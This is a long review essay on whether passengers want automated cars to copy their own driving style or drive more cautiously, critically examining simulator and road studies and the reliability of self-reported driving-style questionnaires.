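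The simple differences in speed and headway are therefore more informative than the similarity scores. They suggest that people in general wanted a more cautious ride than they gave themselves, but not that the fastest drivers wanted the slowest cars.

### Gentler than the driver they think they are

In the 2017 experiment, students mostly liked the ride they believed was their own. Two later studies suggest that people may want a car to drive more gently than they believe they drive themselves.

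Craig and Nojoumian, in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, surveyed 352 people recruited through social media, a polling website and university emails. They answered questions on topics such as speed, lane changes, following distance and acceleration, first about their own driving and then about a self-driving car carrying them. Each answer scored 0 if it was cautious, 0.5 if moderate and 1 if aggressive. For example, driving more than 5 mph under the speed limit scored 0, staying within 5 mph of it scored 0.5, and going more than 5 mph over it scored 1. The average over six questions gave each person one score for their own driving and another for the car's.

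People gave themselves an average score of 0.48 and the car 0.38. This fairly small difference is equivalent to the typical respondent choosing an answer one step more cautious for the car, such as keeping to the limit instead of speeding, on about one question out of six.

Craig and Nojoumian conclude that most people want a less aggressive version of their own driving. Their figures support only part of this, because a difference in averages doesn't show how many people held each preference. They compared the two sets of scores as if they came from separate groups, although the same people had given both. By matching each person's answers, they could have counted how many respondents wanted a car that drove more cautiously than they did, as cautiously, or less so.

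If people want a "version of their own driving", bolder drivers should also want bolder cars. The main evidence for this is a comparison of men and women. Men scored 0.50 for their own driving and 0.44 for the car, while women scored 0.47 and 0.34. The difference between men and women was about four times as large for the car as for their own driving, so they can't simply want their own style with a fixed amount of aggression removed. The pattern also may not hold when people experience the ride. In Haselberger and colleagues' simulator study, men rated the passive car higher than women did, and women rated the sportive car higher than men did.

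Most respondents had probably never ridden in a self-driving car, and they may not have been describing what they would enjoy. The paper treats what people "expect" from a self-driving car and what they "prefer" as the same, but someone might expect a commercial product to obey the speed limit and still find that annoying.

Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, had 24 drivers ride in a moving simulator along about five miles of English country road and village streets. They rode with three controllers. "Defensive" and "Aggressive" were recordings of two other people's driving, and "Turner" was a neural network trained on the driving of ten people. At 24 points on each ride, participants rated it from −5 to +5, for comfort on one day and for naturalness on another. The team defined a natural ride as the one "closest to your own driving",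 so the naturalness ratings compare each ride with how participants believed they drove.

The odds of a high comfort rating were four times as great for the Defensive ride as for the Aggressive one. If the Aggressive ride had a 50% chance of a high rating, the Defensive ride would have an 80% chance. For naturalness, the odds were only 1.9 times as great, which would raise 50% to about 66%. People therefore thought the Defensive ride was somewhat closer to their own driving, but its advantage in comfort was considerably bigger.

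The gap between people's own driving style and the ride they found most comfortable was clearest among those who like thrills. The team used a standard questionnaire on sensation seeking, a taste for intense and risky experiences, to split the participants into 13 lower scorers and 11 higher scorers. The lower scorers found the Defensive ride both the most comfortable and by far the most natural. The higher scorers also found it the most comfortable, although they rated the Aggressive and Defensive rides about equally close to their own driving.

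This is useful evidence against assuming that people want the style they think they have. But nobody rode in a copy of their own driving, so the experiment can't show how the comfortable ride differed from the way participants actually drove. Each human style was also a single recording, so people may have responded to a habit of that particular driver. The Aggressive recording was faster overall, while all three controllers kept roughly the same position in the lane, so speed is a more likely explanation than steering.

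People also want more from a car than comfort. These participants were in a simulator and had nowhere to be, so they had little reason to object to a slow, smooth ride. They might like it less on a daily commute.

### How much more caution, in seconds and metres?

In *The impact of the presence and utilization policy of a dedicated lane*, Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues (2024) took some physical measurements in an experiment on motorway lanes reserved for automated vehicles. They put 48 drivers in a simulator without motion and let them switch between manual and automated driving. In automated mode, the drivers could set the speed, choose a headway of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and press a button to change lane.

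The clearest difference was in lane changes. The total gap between the car ahead and the car behind was 0.53 seconds larger in automated mode when joining the motorway and 0.62 seconds larger when overtaking, which is 15 to 17 metres of extra room at 100 km/h. Some of this may not reflect a preference for caution, because the system carried out the lane change once the driver had pressed the button. People were also more likely to use the automation when the gap was large. They may have handed over the easy lane changes and made the tight ones themselves, which would produce the same difference even if they wanted the car to drive exactly as they do.

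The difference in headway was tiny. When people were following at 1.5 seconds or less, they stayed 0.09 seconds closer when driving manually than with automation, or about 2.4 metres at 100 km/h. When Razmi Rad and colleagues modelled all following at up to three seconds, they found no effect of driving mode. However, nobody could set a headway longer than 1.5 seconds, so anyone who wanted a two-second gap could not choose one.

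People didn't slow down either. On ordinary lanes, their average speed while following other cars was 1.2 to 1.4 km/h higher with automation than when they drove manually. This small increase is the opposite of what Shah and colleagues found.

Studies on real roads have found mixed results for headway. Razmi Rad and colleagues cite a year-long field study in which drivers kept longer headways when using adaptive cruise control, which automatically holds a gap to the car in front. They also cite another field study in which drivers mostly chose the shortest gap available.

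The Federal Highway Administration's *Preferred Following Distance as a Function of Speed* (2022) describes a more direct comparison on public roads around Washington, D.C. Twenty-four people followed another car at speeds from 25 to 65 mph, once by hand and once with adaptive cruise control at its shortest setting. That setting kept a gap of about 1.4 seconds at 40 mph and above, and a fixed distance of about 24 metres at lower speeds. On average, the gaps people kept by hand were close to those they rated comfortable with cruise control.

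Of 804 ratings of the cruise control's gap, 73% were "comfortable", 17% were on the "too far" side and 10% were on the "too close" side. If people generally wanted a machine to leave a longer gap than they leave themselves, we would expect more "too close" ratings. But the Federal Highway Administration researchers tested only one setting, so a longer gap might have been just as comfortable or more so. Their participants were still drivers, with a foot near the brake, and might have judged the same gap differently from the back seat.

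Across these studies, the most consistent preference is for gentle motion. It appears in the results for the passive car on the rural road, the Defensive recording and the smoother rides that people set up for themselves, and all three experiments used simulators that moved. The size of this preference is hard to state. The passive car's limit on sideways acceleration was 0.8 metres per second squared below the average driver's, but that is a difference between two cars on offer, so it doesn't show how gentle a ride people would have picked. The preference for larger gaps in lane changes has the best physical measurement, at about half a second, though it comes from one experiment in which people chose when to use the automation. The evidence on longer headways and lower speeds is mixed. Where researchers reported a size, the difference in headway was under a tenth of a second, and the difference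 in speed was small and towards higher speeds.

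## Which studies find that people prefer their own style, and why do results differ?

Four experiments support the idea that a car should drive like its owner. The strongest is a German Aerospace Center (DLR) study of overtaking on a motorway. Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016) reported in *Should my car drive as I do?* that most drivers preferred their own style or a similar one. *Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?* (Käthner and Griesche, 2017) describes what appear to be the same sessions in more detail, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

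### Seventy-five overtakes and five rides to choose from

In the first session, 41 people, 34 of them men, drove in a moving simulator (the conference abstract gives the number as 43). The researchers told them to drive at 120 km/h, which forced them to overtake slower vehicles. Each person overtook 25 times in each of three situations. The left lane was empty in situation A, had a car travelling at 140 km/h in B, and had a car travelling at 160 km/h in C.

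Software then compared the manoeuvres by speed, sideways acceleration and position on the road at each distance from the vehicle ahead. For each situation, it sorted the drivers into four clusters by style. It also found a representative manoeuvre for each person, which became their own-style replay. This improves on the 2017 experiment, which replayed a single attempt by someone new to the simulator. After 25 overtakes, people have had some practice, and one clumsy attempt is unlikely to become the replay.

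About three months later, 35 of them came back to supervise a level 2 automated car. Every situation had five rides, one typical of each cluster and one that replayed the person's own driving. People experienced three of the five in a row, for about 40 seconds each, and said which was best and which was worst, then repeated this with other sets of three.

This is called best-worst scaling. A ride's score is the number of times a person called it best, minus the number of times they called it worst, divided by the number of times they rated it. In Käthner and Griesche's example, a participant rates one ride six times and calls it best twice and worst once, so its score is (2 − 1) / 6, or about 0.17. Six is the expected number of ratings because five rides can form ten different sets of three, and each ride belongs to six of them. Someone who ranked the five rides consistently would give their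 favourite a score of 1, the next 0.5, and the others 0, −0.5 and −1.

The method makes people choose among the rides, so it doesn't matter if some people tend to give higher marks than others. But each person's five scores always add up to zero, so someone who disliked all five rides could have the same scores as someone who enjoyed them all.

On average, people rated the replay of their own driving positively in all three situations, though the scores varied. In each situation they rated one ride significantly worse than the others, one with smaller safety distances and more sideways acceleration. According to Griesche and colleagues, all the participants disliked this kind of driving, including those who drove that way themselves. Those drivers wanted the car to keep larger distances and change lanes more gently. A few other participants also preferred a style contrary to their own.

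The evidence that people prefer their own style is weaker than it first appears. If everyone called the harshest ride the worst, it would score −1 and the other four would average +0.25, because the scores sum to zero. A person's own replay could therefore get a positive score just because it wasn't the harshest ride. "Own or similar" is also a broad category. Someone choosing at random among the other four rides would pick either their own replay or the one typical of their own cluster half the time, and more often if a neighbouring cluster also counted as similar.

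### Could the car predict what each person wanted?

Käthner and Griesche also built a function that used a person's own driving to predict which automated style they would like. They compared it with the simplest alternative, giving everyone the style with the best average score.

| Situation | Same style for everyone | Style predicted from manual driving | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Left lane empty | 0.41 | 0.48 | 17% |
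| B. Car at 140 km/h in left lane | 0.23 | 0.40 | 74% |
| C. Car at 160 km/h in left lane | 0.23 | 0.48 | 110% |

The scores for the shared style help explain why the gains differ so much. In situations B and C, the most popular style scored only 0.23, about what each of the other styles would get if everyone rejected the harshest one and had no common favourite among the rest. People seem to have agreed only on what they disliked, so treating them individually could help a lot. With the left lane empty, they agreed more, and prediction added little. The predicted styles scored between 0.40 and 0.48, close to the 0.5 that a consistent person would give their second favourite.

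The function could learn that people want a car to drive differently from them, for example that people who cut in sharply want a car that doesn't. The result therefore supports using manual driving to help predict what someone wants, which is a weaker claim than that they want the car to drive as they do.

It is unclear from the slides whether the researchers tested the function on new drivers. If they tested it on the same 35 people they had used to build it, some of the gain would not be real. If people were equally likely to prefer either of two styles, regardless of how they drive, the more popular style in a group of 36 would suit about 57% of them on average, because chance rarely produces an exact tie. If the same people were split into four groups of nine by birthday and each group was given its own favourite, about 64% would get the style they prefer, although birthdays predict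 nothing. The gain in situation A is small enough to have arisen this way. The gains in B and C are larger and harder to dismiss, but a flexible function can fit a lot of noise in data from 35 people.

### Older drivers who wanted to go faster

Hartwich, Pech and colleagues at Chemnitz University of Technology found different preferences in two age groups. *Abschlussbericht „DriveMe“*, the final report of a German research project, describes their experiment with 20 people aged 25 to 45 and 20 people over 65. After five minutes of practice, the participants drove on a country road and a motorway in a simulator that didn't move. About six weeks later, they sat in the driver's seat for three automated rides, during which the pedals and steering wheel had no effect. One ride replayed their own drive, and the other two replayed drives by other participants, picked at random.

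Younger people tended to find their own driving more comfortable than the strangers' driving, and older people tended to find it less comfortable. This difference between the age groups was statistically significant (p = .012). Across all 40 participants, neither kind of ride was more comfortable. Participants also pressed a hand control harder the more uncomfortable they felt. Its readings again suggested that younger people were more at ease with their own style, but the difference between the age groups could easily have been chance (p = .153). Older people clearly enjoyed the strangers' driving more than their own, while younger people showed no such effect.

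The older participants' preference for speed is mostly about enjoyment. Hartwich and colleagues compared the speed of each ride with that of the person's own drive. Among older people, the faster the ride was by comparison, the more they enjoyed it (a correlation of .38), but relative speed had no connection with how comfortable they found it (−.01). They might have enjoyed the faster rides without wanting to travel that way on every journey.

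The replays are also a problem, because the team showed strangers only drives that were free of mistakes, such as accidents, and of behaviour that would look odd in an automated car, such as missing the motorway exit. Only 16 of the 40 recordings qualified. As the team describe the procedure, everybody still rode in a replay of their own drive, so up to 24 people compared a flawed recording of themselves with two clean recordings of others. If older people made most of the mistakes, this could explain much of their preference for other people's driving, but the team don't report how many of the rejected drives came from each age group. Younger people tended to find their own driving more comfortable, even though some of them must also have ridden in flawed recordings of themselves, unless nearly all the clean recordings were theirs.

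The hand control also showed where in the drive a familiar style helped. The younger participants' discomfort rose sharply at a red light and on the motorway exit in strangers' drives, but hardly at all in their own. It rose even when the car drove as they did at a junction with waiting traffic and on the slip road onto the motorway. In interviews, people explained that they didn't know whether the car had noticed the other vehicles, a problem that no driving style would have fully solved.

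The team then tried a real car on a closed track with 20 younger drivers, 18 of whom had been in the simulator experiment. The car accelerated to 30 km/h, held that speed and braked for a stop sign, using the driver's own speed profile, a fast one or a slow one. The slow profile braked earlier and in steps, and people liked it least. They found the fast profile's braking slightly more pleasant than their own (p = .043), and they pressed the hand control least during the fast ride. Everyone rode with their own profile first, which may have affected the results. The team had also chosen the fast profile because people in the simulator had found it brisk but safe, whereas the recordings of the drivers' own profiles had not been tested beforehand.

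Hartwich and colleagues came to doubt that copying each person's driving style was the best approach. They thought a single style that suits most people was more likely to work, perhaps with a few variations to choose from. In the interviews, people of all ages said in much the same terms that they wanted a car that drives briskly without jerking and looks ahead.

### What counted as "personalised" or "matched"

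*Exploring Personalised Autonomous Vehicles to Influence User Trust* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared a personalised car with a cautious standard one. The 36 participants drove a simulated city road with a 50 km/h limit, where they met a traffic light about to change, a car trying to overtake them and a truck slowing to about 30 km/h. The personalised car took its speed and acceleration from each participant's manual drive and responded to the three events as that participant had. If someone had sped up to get through the light, for example, the car did too.

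The personalised car imitated each participant's driving only loosely. Across participants, the car's speed correlated at .67 with the person's own speed, and its acceleration correlated at .39 with theirs. It also seems to have driven better than the participants did, since they said it made fewer errors in following traffic rules than human drivers.

Ten traffic police officers helped define the standard car. It kept safe distances, seldom overtook and cruised at 40 km/h, well under the limit. It never accelerated at more than a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity, so it would take at least eleven seconds to reach that speed from a standstill.

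People trusted the personalised car more, giving it 4.32 out of 7 against 3.88 for the standard car (p = .045). They also rated it higher for comfort, at 5.0 out of 6 against 4.6, but this difference was not significant. The standard car's generic, cautious style was therefore not rated higher on either measure. But participants complained that the standard car was inflexible, could have gone faster and failed to react when other road users wanted to change lanes. They may have trusted the personalised car more because it responded sensibly to traffic, regardless of whose driving it copied. A further ride in a car personalised to somebody else would have shown whether the match to their own style mattered.

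The trust questionnaire is also biased towards a car that copies the passenger's driving style. One of its twelve statements is "I am familiar with the system", and people have good reason to agree with this if the car drives as they do. If the personalised car scored two points higher on this statement alone, its average trust score would rise by 0.17, which is more than a third of the difference between the two cars' scores.

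Ma and Zhang, in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, used a much broader definition of a match. They gave 89 people a questionnaire about aggressive driving, excluded the 27 with moderate scores, and recruited 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers from the rest. Each person then rode in either an aggressive or a defensive automated car, and could take over by pressing a button. The car counted as matched if it and the driver were both aggressive or both defensive. Because drivers were classified by the questionnaire and not by how they drove in the simulator, the experiment is about the style people believed they had.

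The label "aggressive" covers some fairly ordinary drivers. The questionnaire has 24 questions, each scored from 0 (never) to 4 (very often). Men counted as aggressive if they scored at least 30 in total, an average of 1.25 per question, and women if they scored at least 21. The defensive car wasn't especially timid either, averaging 45 mph, exactly the speed limit. The aggressive car averaged 52 mph and braked almost twice as hard when approaching a junction. In one of the four dangerous situations, it came within 2.5 seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead, compared with 4.5 seconds for the defensive car.

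Ma and Zhang found that the effect of the car's style on trust, acceptance and the number of takeovers depended significantly on the driver's own style. They concluded that a car can gain trust by driving in its user's style, but warned designers to be careful with aggressive driving. In *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust*, Chen, Huang and Zhang found the same kind of dependence in a survey of 204 people.

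A result like this could mean that aggressive drivers prefer an aggressive car, or that they prefer a defensive car by a smaller margin than defensive drivers do. In both cases the effect of the car's style depends on the driver, but matching the car to the driver would be the right choice for everyone only in the first. Nobody in Ma and Zhang's experiment rode in both cars, so it can't show which one any particular person would have chosen. Leaving out moderate drivers also makes matching look more important than it would be among the general public, because moderate drivers have the least to gain from it.

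### How the designs differ

The experiments on the two sides gave people very different choices.

| Experiment | What stood for the person's own style | What else they could ride in | Part of the drive | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Käthner and Griesche | Replay of a typical overtake | Four styles based on participants' driving | One manoeuvre | Supervisor |
| Hartwich and colleagues, simulator | Replay of one drive | Two strangers' drives | Whole route | Passenger in the driver's seat |
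| Sun and colleagues | Similar speed, acceleration and reactions | One slow standard car | Short route with three events | In the driver's seat |
| Ma and Zhang | A car from the same half of the scale | Nothing, as each person rode in one car | Twelve situations | Could take over |
| Basu and colleagues | Replay with smoothed steering | Aggressive car, defensive car, a stranger's drive | Four short tasks | Passenger |
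| Haselberger and colleagues | Replay of steering only | Three computer-steered cars | Whole route | Passenger |

The results probably differ mainly because the studies offered different alternatives to people's own style. In Haselberger and colleagues' experiment, participants preferred a car whose settings came from gentle but real human driving to a replay of their own driving. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the cautious alternative was so slow and unresponsive that people found it annoying. The Chemnitz simulator experiment didn't include a deliberately cautious car. When the same team added designed profiles on the test track, younger drivers no longer clearly favoured their own driving.

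A missing middle option can have a similar effect. Ma and Zhang cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues with aggressive, moderate and conservative cars, in which most moderate drivers trusted the moderate car more than the other two. If the researchers had offered only the two extremes, many of these drivers might have picked the conservative car, and the result would have counted as evidence that people prefer cautious cars.

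The copies of people's driving also differed in quality. At DLR, people rode in a typical example of a manoeuvre they had practised 25 times. Sun and colleagues used a controller that followed people's habits but made fewer mistakes than they did, and Ma and Zhang used a programmed car. These versions leave out much of the clumsiness that a raw replay includes. Basu and colleagues and Haselberger and colleagues used recordings of people who were still getting used to the simulator, and their replays did worse. The younger drivers in Chemnitz are an exception, since they tended to prefer their own driving after only five minutes of practice.

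Whether people judge a single manoeuvre or a whole drive seems to matter less. The DLR experiment found that people preferred their own style in one manoeuvre, but *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* (Madigan, Louw and Merat, 2018) cites a study of another, passing bicycles and scooters, that suggests a preference for caution. People trusted the car more and felt more comfortable when it steered out earlier and left more room, even if they didn't drive that way themselves. Preferences do still change between situations within an experiment, as they did at DLR, so an average over a whole drive can hide that someone likes their own braking but dislikes their own lane changes.

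Results also depend on how carefully the participants already drive. Careful drivers have little reason to want more caution, and the slowest may want less, as the older group in Chemnitz did. The DLR participants were told to drive at 120 km/h, so the experiment couldn't test whether fast drivers want the car to drive more slowly. Participants could mainly vary how close they got before changing lanes and how sharply they steered, and the boldest drivers in those respects did want something more cautious.

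The person's role may also matter, but the evidence is thin. People supervised the car at DLR and could take over in Ma and Zhang's experiment, and in both experiments they tended to prefer their own style. Sun and colleagues describe a Wizard-of-Oz study by Yusof and colleagues in which people rode in the back seat on real roads, and both assertive and defensive drivers preferred a defensive ride. This would fit the idea that people want more caution when they have less control, but the younger Chemnitz participants had no control either and leaned towards their own style. Madigan and colleagues compared two levels of automation directly and found that people generally preferred the higher one. But the lower level required them to take over for every lane change, so we can infer little from this result about which driving style suits which role.

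Some of the disagreement comes from putting speed and smoothness on the same scale. A car that goes faster but brakes gently is more aggressive in one way and more defensive in another. In Chemnitz, older participants enjoyed faster rides, and participants of all ages said they didn't want jerky ones. The studies that found a preference for cautious driving also agree much more about gentle motion than about low speed.

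### One simple rule can produce both results

Suppose that people differ in what they want, but almost everyone dislikes aggressive driving. In a simple model, each person wants a ride halfway between their own style and a fairly careful one that scores +1.0 for defensiveness. An aggressive driver at −1.0 would then want a ride at 0, an average driver at 0 would want one at +0.5, and a careful driver at +1.0 would want their own style. Each person chooses the available ride closest to the one they want.

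The table shows what these three invented drivers would choose in three invented experiments. Each experiment offers a perfect replay of the person's own driving, but the alternatives differ between experiments.

| Driver's own style | Ride they want | Alternatives: −1.2 and +0.7 | Alternative: +2.0 | Alternatives: −1.4, −0.5, +0.3 and +1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0 | +0.7 | Own | +0.3 |
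| 0 | +0.5 | +0.7 | Own | +0.3 |
| +1.0 | +1.0 | Own | Own | Own |

The three drivers' wishes stay the same, but their choices depend on which alternatives to their own style are offered. If the alternatives are an aggressive car and a moderately defensive one, roughly as in the 2017 study, two of the three choose a more cautious ride than their own, and researchers would conclude that people want caution. If the only alternative is an extremely cautious car, all three choose their own style, and researchers would conclude that people want a car that drives as they do. If there are four alternatives spread along the scale, as at DLR, two of the three choose their own style or one close to it, the aggressive driver wants something gentler, and nobody picks the harshest ride.

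The rule can also produce a result like Ma and Zhang's even if no one wants an aggressive car. Suppose there is no replay and people rate a car lower the further it is from the ride they want. The driver at −1.0 wants a ride at 0, which is 1.2 points from the aggressive car at −1.2 and 0.7 points from the defensive car at +0.7, so this driver mildly prefers the defensive car. The driver at +1.0 wants a ride at +1.0, which is 2.2 points from the aggressive car and 0.3 from the defensive one, so this driver strongly prefers the defensive car. The effect of the car's style on ratings therefore depends on the driver, even though both drivers prefer the defensive car.

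Drivers who are more careful than +1.0 want a brisker ride than they give themselves. For example, someone at +2.0 would want a ride at +1.5. The older people in Chemnitz also preferred a brisker ride than their own, although the flawed replays may account for part of that preference.

A rule this flexible could fit many sets of results, and the halfway point is only an example. Noisy measurement can also create a similar pattern. Someone who drove more aggressively than usual on the day of the recording would seem to want a more cautious car, even if they only wanted their normal style. This is a serious problem when a single drive represents a person's style. It is a smaller one at DLR, where researchers had 25 overtakes per situation, and people who left small margins still wanted larger ones.

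Differences between individuals seem to be more than random variation. *Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* reports that people differ strongly in how much discomfort they feel in an automated car, and that each person's level stays fairly stable over a year. It recommends letting people select a driving style or having the car adapt to their discomfort as it drives.

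A better experiment would record each person's driving several times, offer everyone the same wide range of smooth rides, and plot the style each person prefers against the style they drive. If people prefer their own style, the points will lie along the line where the two are equal. If everyone prefers the same style, the line will be flat. The DLR results suggest something in between. People who drove with small margins wanted larger ones, which counts against copying their driving exactly. But predictions based on each person's driving beat the best single style, so giving everyone the same car also seems wrong, provided that the predictions work for new drivers.

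## Do people know how they drive?

A designer could ask owners to describe their driving when they set up the car, instead of recording how they drive. The descriptions would be only roughly accurate. People who call themselves risky drivers tend to accelerate and corner harder than others, but the link is weak. The inaccuracy might not matter, because students in the 2017 experiment preferred the ride they believed was most like their own driving. If people want a car that matches how they see themselves, the designer could still be right to follow a mistaken description. But the students may have said a ride was like their own driving just because they liked it best, in which case self-descriptions would be much less useful to the designer.

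### Rank, figures and recognition

People can know how they drive in several senses. They may know how they rank among other drivers, know figures such as their usual speed or their headway in seconds, or recognise their own driving when a car reproduces it.

Drivers can know how they rank against others without knowing their actual figures. If three drivers keep headways of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds but estimate them at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, their estimates put them in the right order, but each is one second too high. The correlation between the estimates and the measurements is still 1, because an error that everyone shares doesn't affect it. Studies of self-reported driving mostly publish correlations, which show whether people know their rank but give little evidence of whether they know their figures.

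It is even harder to infer from a questionnaire whether people would recognize their own driving style as passengers. A driver may know from experience at the wheel that they brake late, but late braking may feel quite different to them in the passenger seat.

### Questionnaires against recordings

Several teams have checked the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory against recorded driving. *The multidimensional driving style inventory* describes the original version, which has eight styles: dissociative (easily distracted), anxious, risky, angry, high-velocity, distress-reduction (doing relaxing things at the wheel), patient, and careful. Many later versions merge these into six. Researchers score each style separately, so a person can score high on both "careful" and "anxious".

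*Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (Haselberger, Schick and Müller, 2024) compared these scores with driving on real roads. Sixty-two people filled in a German version and then drove a Porsche Cayenne for 72 km around Kempten in Bavaria, with a companion who gave only directions. The team calculated 180 measures of each person's driving on rural roads, such as sideways acceleration, jerk and how much they cut corners, and correlated them all with the six style scores, allowing for age and gender.

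Of the 1,080 correlations, 31 were significant at the .01 level. Chance alone would produce about 11, so there was probably some real connection. But many of the measures overlap, such as the mean and the median of the same acceleration, so the 31 are far from independent. The largest correlation was .47, between the "risky" score and how widely people's acceleration and braking varied. Even if none of the correlations were real, the largest would typically be about .43 in a group of this size, assuming all 1,080 were independent. Overlap between the measures would lower that figure somewhat.

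The "careful" score, which a designer would probably most want to use, was significantly related only to two versions of one measure of sideways acceleration. The questionnaire was also almost no help in predicting the path people took through bends. Haselberger and colleagues still conclude that it has predictive value, though they accept that it can't replace detailed measurements of steering.

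*The relationship between the Driver Behavior Questionnaire, Sensation Seeking Scale* (De Winter, Dreger and colleagues, 2018) gives a steadier estimate from a much larger American dataset, which recorded the everyday driving of 2,737 people over an average of 1.3 years. The drivers had also answered a questionnaire about their slips, lapses and deliberate violations, such as speeding.

| Recorded behaviour | Correlation with self-reported violations | Correlation with sensation seeking |
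|---|---|---|
| Hard right turns per mile | .24 | .27 |
| Hard left turns per mile | .21 | .27 |
| Near-crashes | .20 | .20 |
| Hard starts per mile | .07 | .10 |
| Hard stops per mile | .04 | .08 |

A correlation of .24 is real but not much use for setting up one person's car. If a designer picked two drivers at random and guessed that the one who admitted to more violations also made more hard right turns, the guess would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For hard stops, it would be right about 51% of the time. Asking people whether they like thrills predicted their driving slightly better than asking about their violations, even though the thrill questions are about personality, not specifically driving.

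These low figures don't prove that people don't know how they drive. Someone can truthfully admit to speeding on motorways and still take corners gently. The number of hard turns per mile also depends on how many corners are on a person's usual routes. A questionnaire that asked about hard cornering might do better, but de Winter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which self-reported violations correlated at only .24 with recorded speed, even though those two measures are closer in content.

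Other checks of the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory had similar results. *The value of self-report measures as indicators of driving behaviors* (2016) compared the scores of 151 young drivers with data from recorders in their vehicles. Those with high risky or hostile scores drove more riskily, and those with high careful or anxious scores drove less riskily. In *The relation between self-reported driving style and driving behaviour*, Hooft van Huysduynen, Terken and Eggen (2018) found modest correlations between the two among 88 people who drove a simulator for half an hour. *The correlation between self-assessment and observation* also reports a modest correlation, for 41 drivers on Malaysian roads.

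Researchers draw different conclusions from such results, partly because they use questionnaires for different purposes. Hooft van Huysduynen and colleagues recommend the inventory for choosing participants with varied driving styles. A weak link between reported and actual driving is enough for that purpose, but not for designing a car that has to suit one particular person. In *The relationship between self-reported and actual driving-related behaviours*, Bailey and Wundersitz (2019) discuss twenty studies in which the match was inconsistent, and note that the most commonly suspected cause is people's wish to give respectable answers.

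There is less evidence on whether people know their own driving figures, such as their speed. Haselberger and colleagues asked their participants how fast they like to travel on the motorway, and the average answers were 151 km/h for women and 145 km/h for men. Their analysis concentrates on rural bends, but the test route included 20 km of motorway and the dataset is public, so other researchers could compare each person's answer with their recorded speed.

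### Nearly everyone is a careful driver

When Haselberger and colleagues labelled each person by their highest style score, 87% came out as "careful", but the companions who had sat beside them in the car disagreed. The team then rescored the same answers by how far each person stood above or below the group's average for each style, and all six styles appeared. Most people agree more readily that they are careful than that they are angry or reckless, so the scores are useful for showing who agrees more strongly than others.

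The best-known study of how drivers overrate themselves is Ola Svenson's *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?* (1981). Svenson asked 161 students in the United States and Sweden to rank themselves against the others in their group. Among the Americans, 93% placed themselves in the more skilful half and 88% in the safer half. The Swedish figures were 69% and 77%.

Some of these students must have been wrong, but not necessarily unreasonable. In *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011), the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed that a majority can reasonably believe they are probably better than average. Suppose 50 of 100 drivers are safe and never crash, while the other 50 each have a 40% chance of crashing over some period. Nobody knows which kind they are. At the end, about 20 people have crashed and 80 haven't, and 50 of those 80 are safe drivers. Each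 of the 80 therefore has a 62.5% chance of being in the safer half, so 80% of drivers would reasonably place themselves there.

Benoît and Dubra later tested the idea with the psychologist Don Moore, using quizzes instead of driving. People ranked themselves higher than this reasoning could explain, which suggests that some of the effect is real overconfidence. Drivers may also disagree about what good driving is. If a cautious driver values long gaps and a fast driver values quick reactions, both can be above average by their own standards.

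A designer can handle this kind of bias more easily than random error. If everyone overstated their caution by the same amount, the car could subtract that amount. But the low correlations suggest that the error varies from person to person, and no fixed correction can remove that variation.

### Recognising one's own driving

In the 2017 study, roughly half the students failed to pick out the replay of their own driving on any given task. In their later simulator study, Haselberger and colleagues asked people after each ride to choose one of four descriptions of the driving: "passive", "like on rails", "sportive" or "similar to mine". People chose "similar to mine" for 48% of the replays of their own steering. Guessing would give 25%, so they seem to have partly recognized it.

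But the 48% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people also called the other cars' driving "similar to mine", which is a natural answer for any unremarkable ride. If they said it of 40% of the lane-centre rides, for example, they were barely recognising their own driving. They did identify the sportive car 80% of the time, so they could at least tell when a car was driving hard.

In *Comparing Subjective Similarity of Automated Driving Styles to Objective Distance-Based Similarity*, Kamaraj, Lee and colleagues (2023) investigated how people judge whether an automated car drives like them. Twenty-four people drove through simulated junctions, some of which required a stop, then rode through the same junctions in conservative, moderate and aggressive automated cars. They rated how similar each car's driving was to their own. The team compared these ratings with several measures of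 the difference between the car's speed and the person's.

One measure, Euclidean distance, squares the difference between the two speeds at each moment, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Another, dynamic time warping, first stretches or squeezes the timing so that similar shapes line up. Suppose a person's speed at one-second intervals is 40, 30, 20, 10, 0 and 0 km/h, and the car brakes the same way one second later, at 40, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. The Euclidean distance is 20 km/h, because four of the six readings differ by 10, while the time-warping distance is zero.

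Euclidean distance predicted people's similarity ratings best, which suggests that they noticed when the car slowed down as well as how. It predicted ratings for the approach to the junction but not for pulling away. A car could therefore seem familiar because it brakes when its owner would, even if it accelerates differently. The result also suggests that people's sense of similarity is related to how they actually drive, although they may still have trouble recognizing a replay of their own driving.

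### Self-image, or a name for what they like?

The students in the 2017 experiment gave both ratings in the same interview, so the results can't show whether their self-image shaped what they liked or whether they liked a ride and then said it resembled their own driving. Some people may also give a pleasant ride high marks for everything. Interviewing more students in the same way would measure the link between the ratings more precisely, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

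Basu and colleagues had the data to partly test whether self-image shapes preference. The students placed themselves on the scale from conservative to adventurous before they took any rides, so liking a ride can't have influenced their answers. If self-image does shape preference, students who called themselves adventurous should have chosen bolder rides than others who drove the same way. The paper doesn't report this comparison, and it would have shown little with fifteen students, most of them near the middle of the scale.

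Ma and Zhang also measured self-image before the ride, using a questionnaire to sort drivers by style. They found that aggressive and defensive drivers responded differently to the car's style, which fits the self-image explanation. But self-reports partly reflect how people really drive, so the drivers may have been responding to their real habits rather than their self-image.

Peng and colleagues had people rate comfort and closeness to their own driving on different days, which makes it harder for one answer to influence the other. The thrill-seekers found the defensive ride the most comfortable, yet rated it about as close to their own driving as the aggressive ride. If people always claimed the ride they liked as their own, this group should have rated the defensive ride as closer to their driving. If self-image determined what they liked, they should have found the two rides about equally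 comfortable. Neither explanation seems sufficient on its own, though the group had only eleven people, and finding a ride comfortable isn't the same as wanting that car for everyday use.

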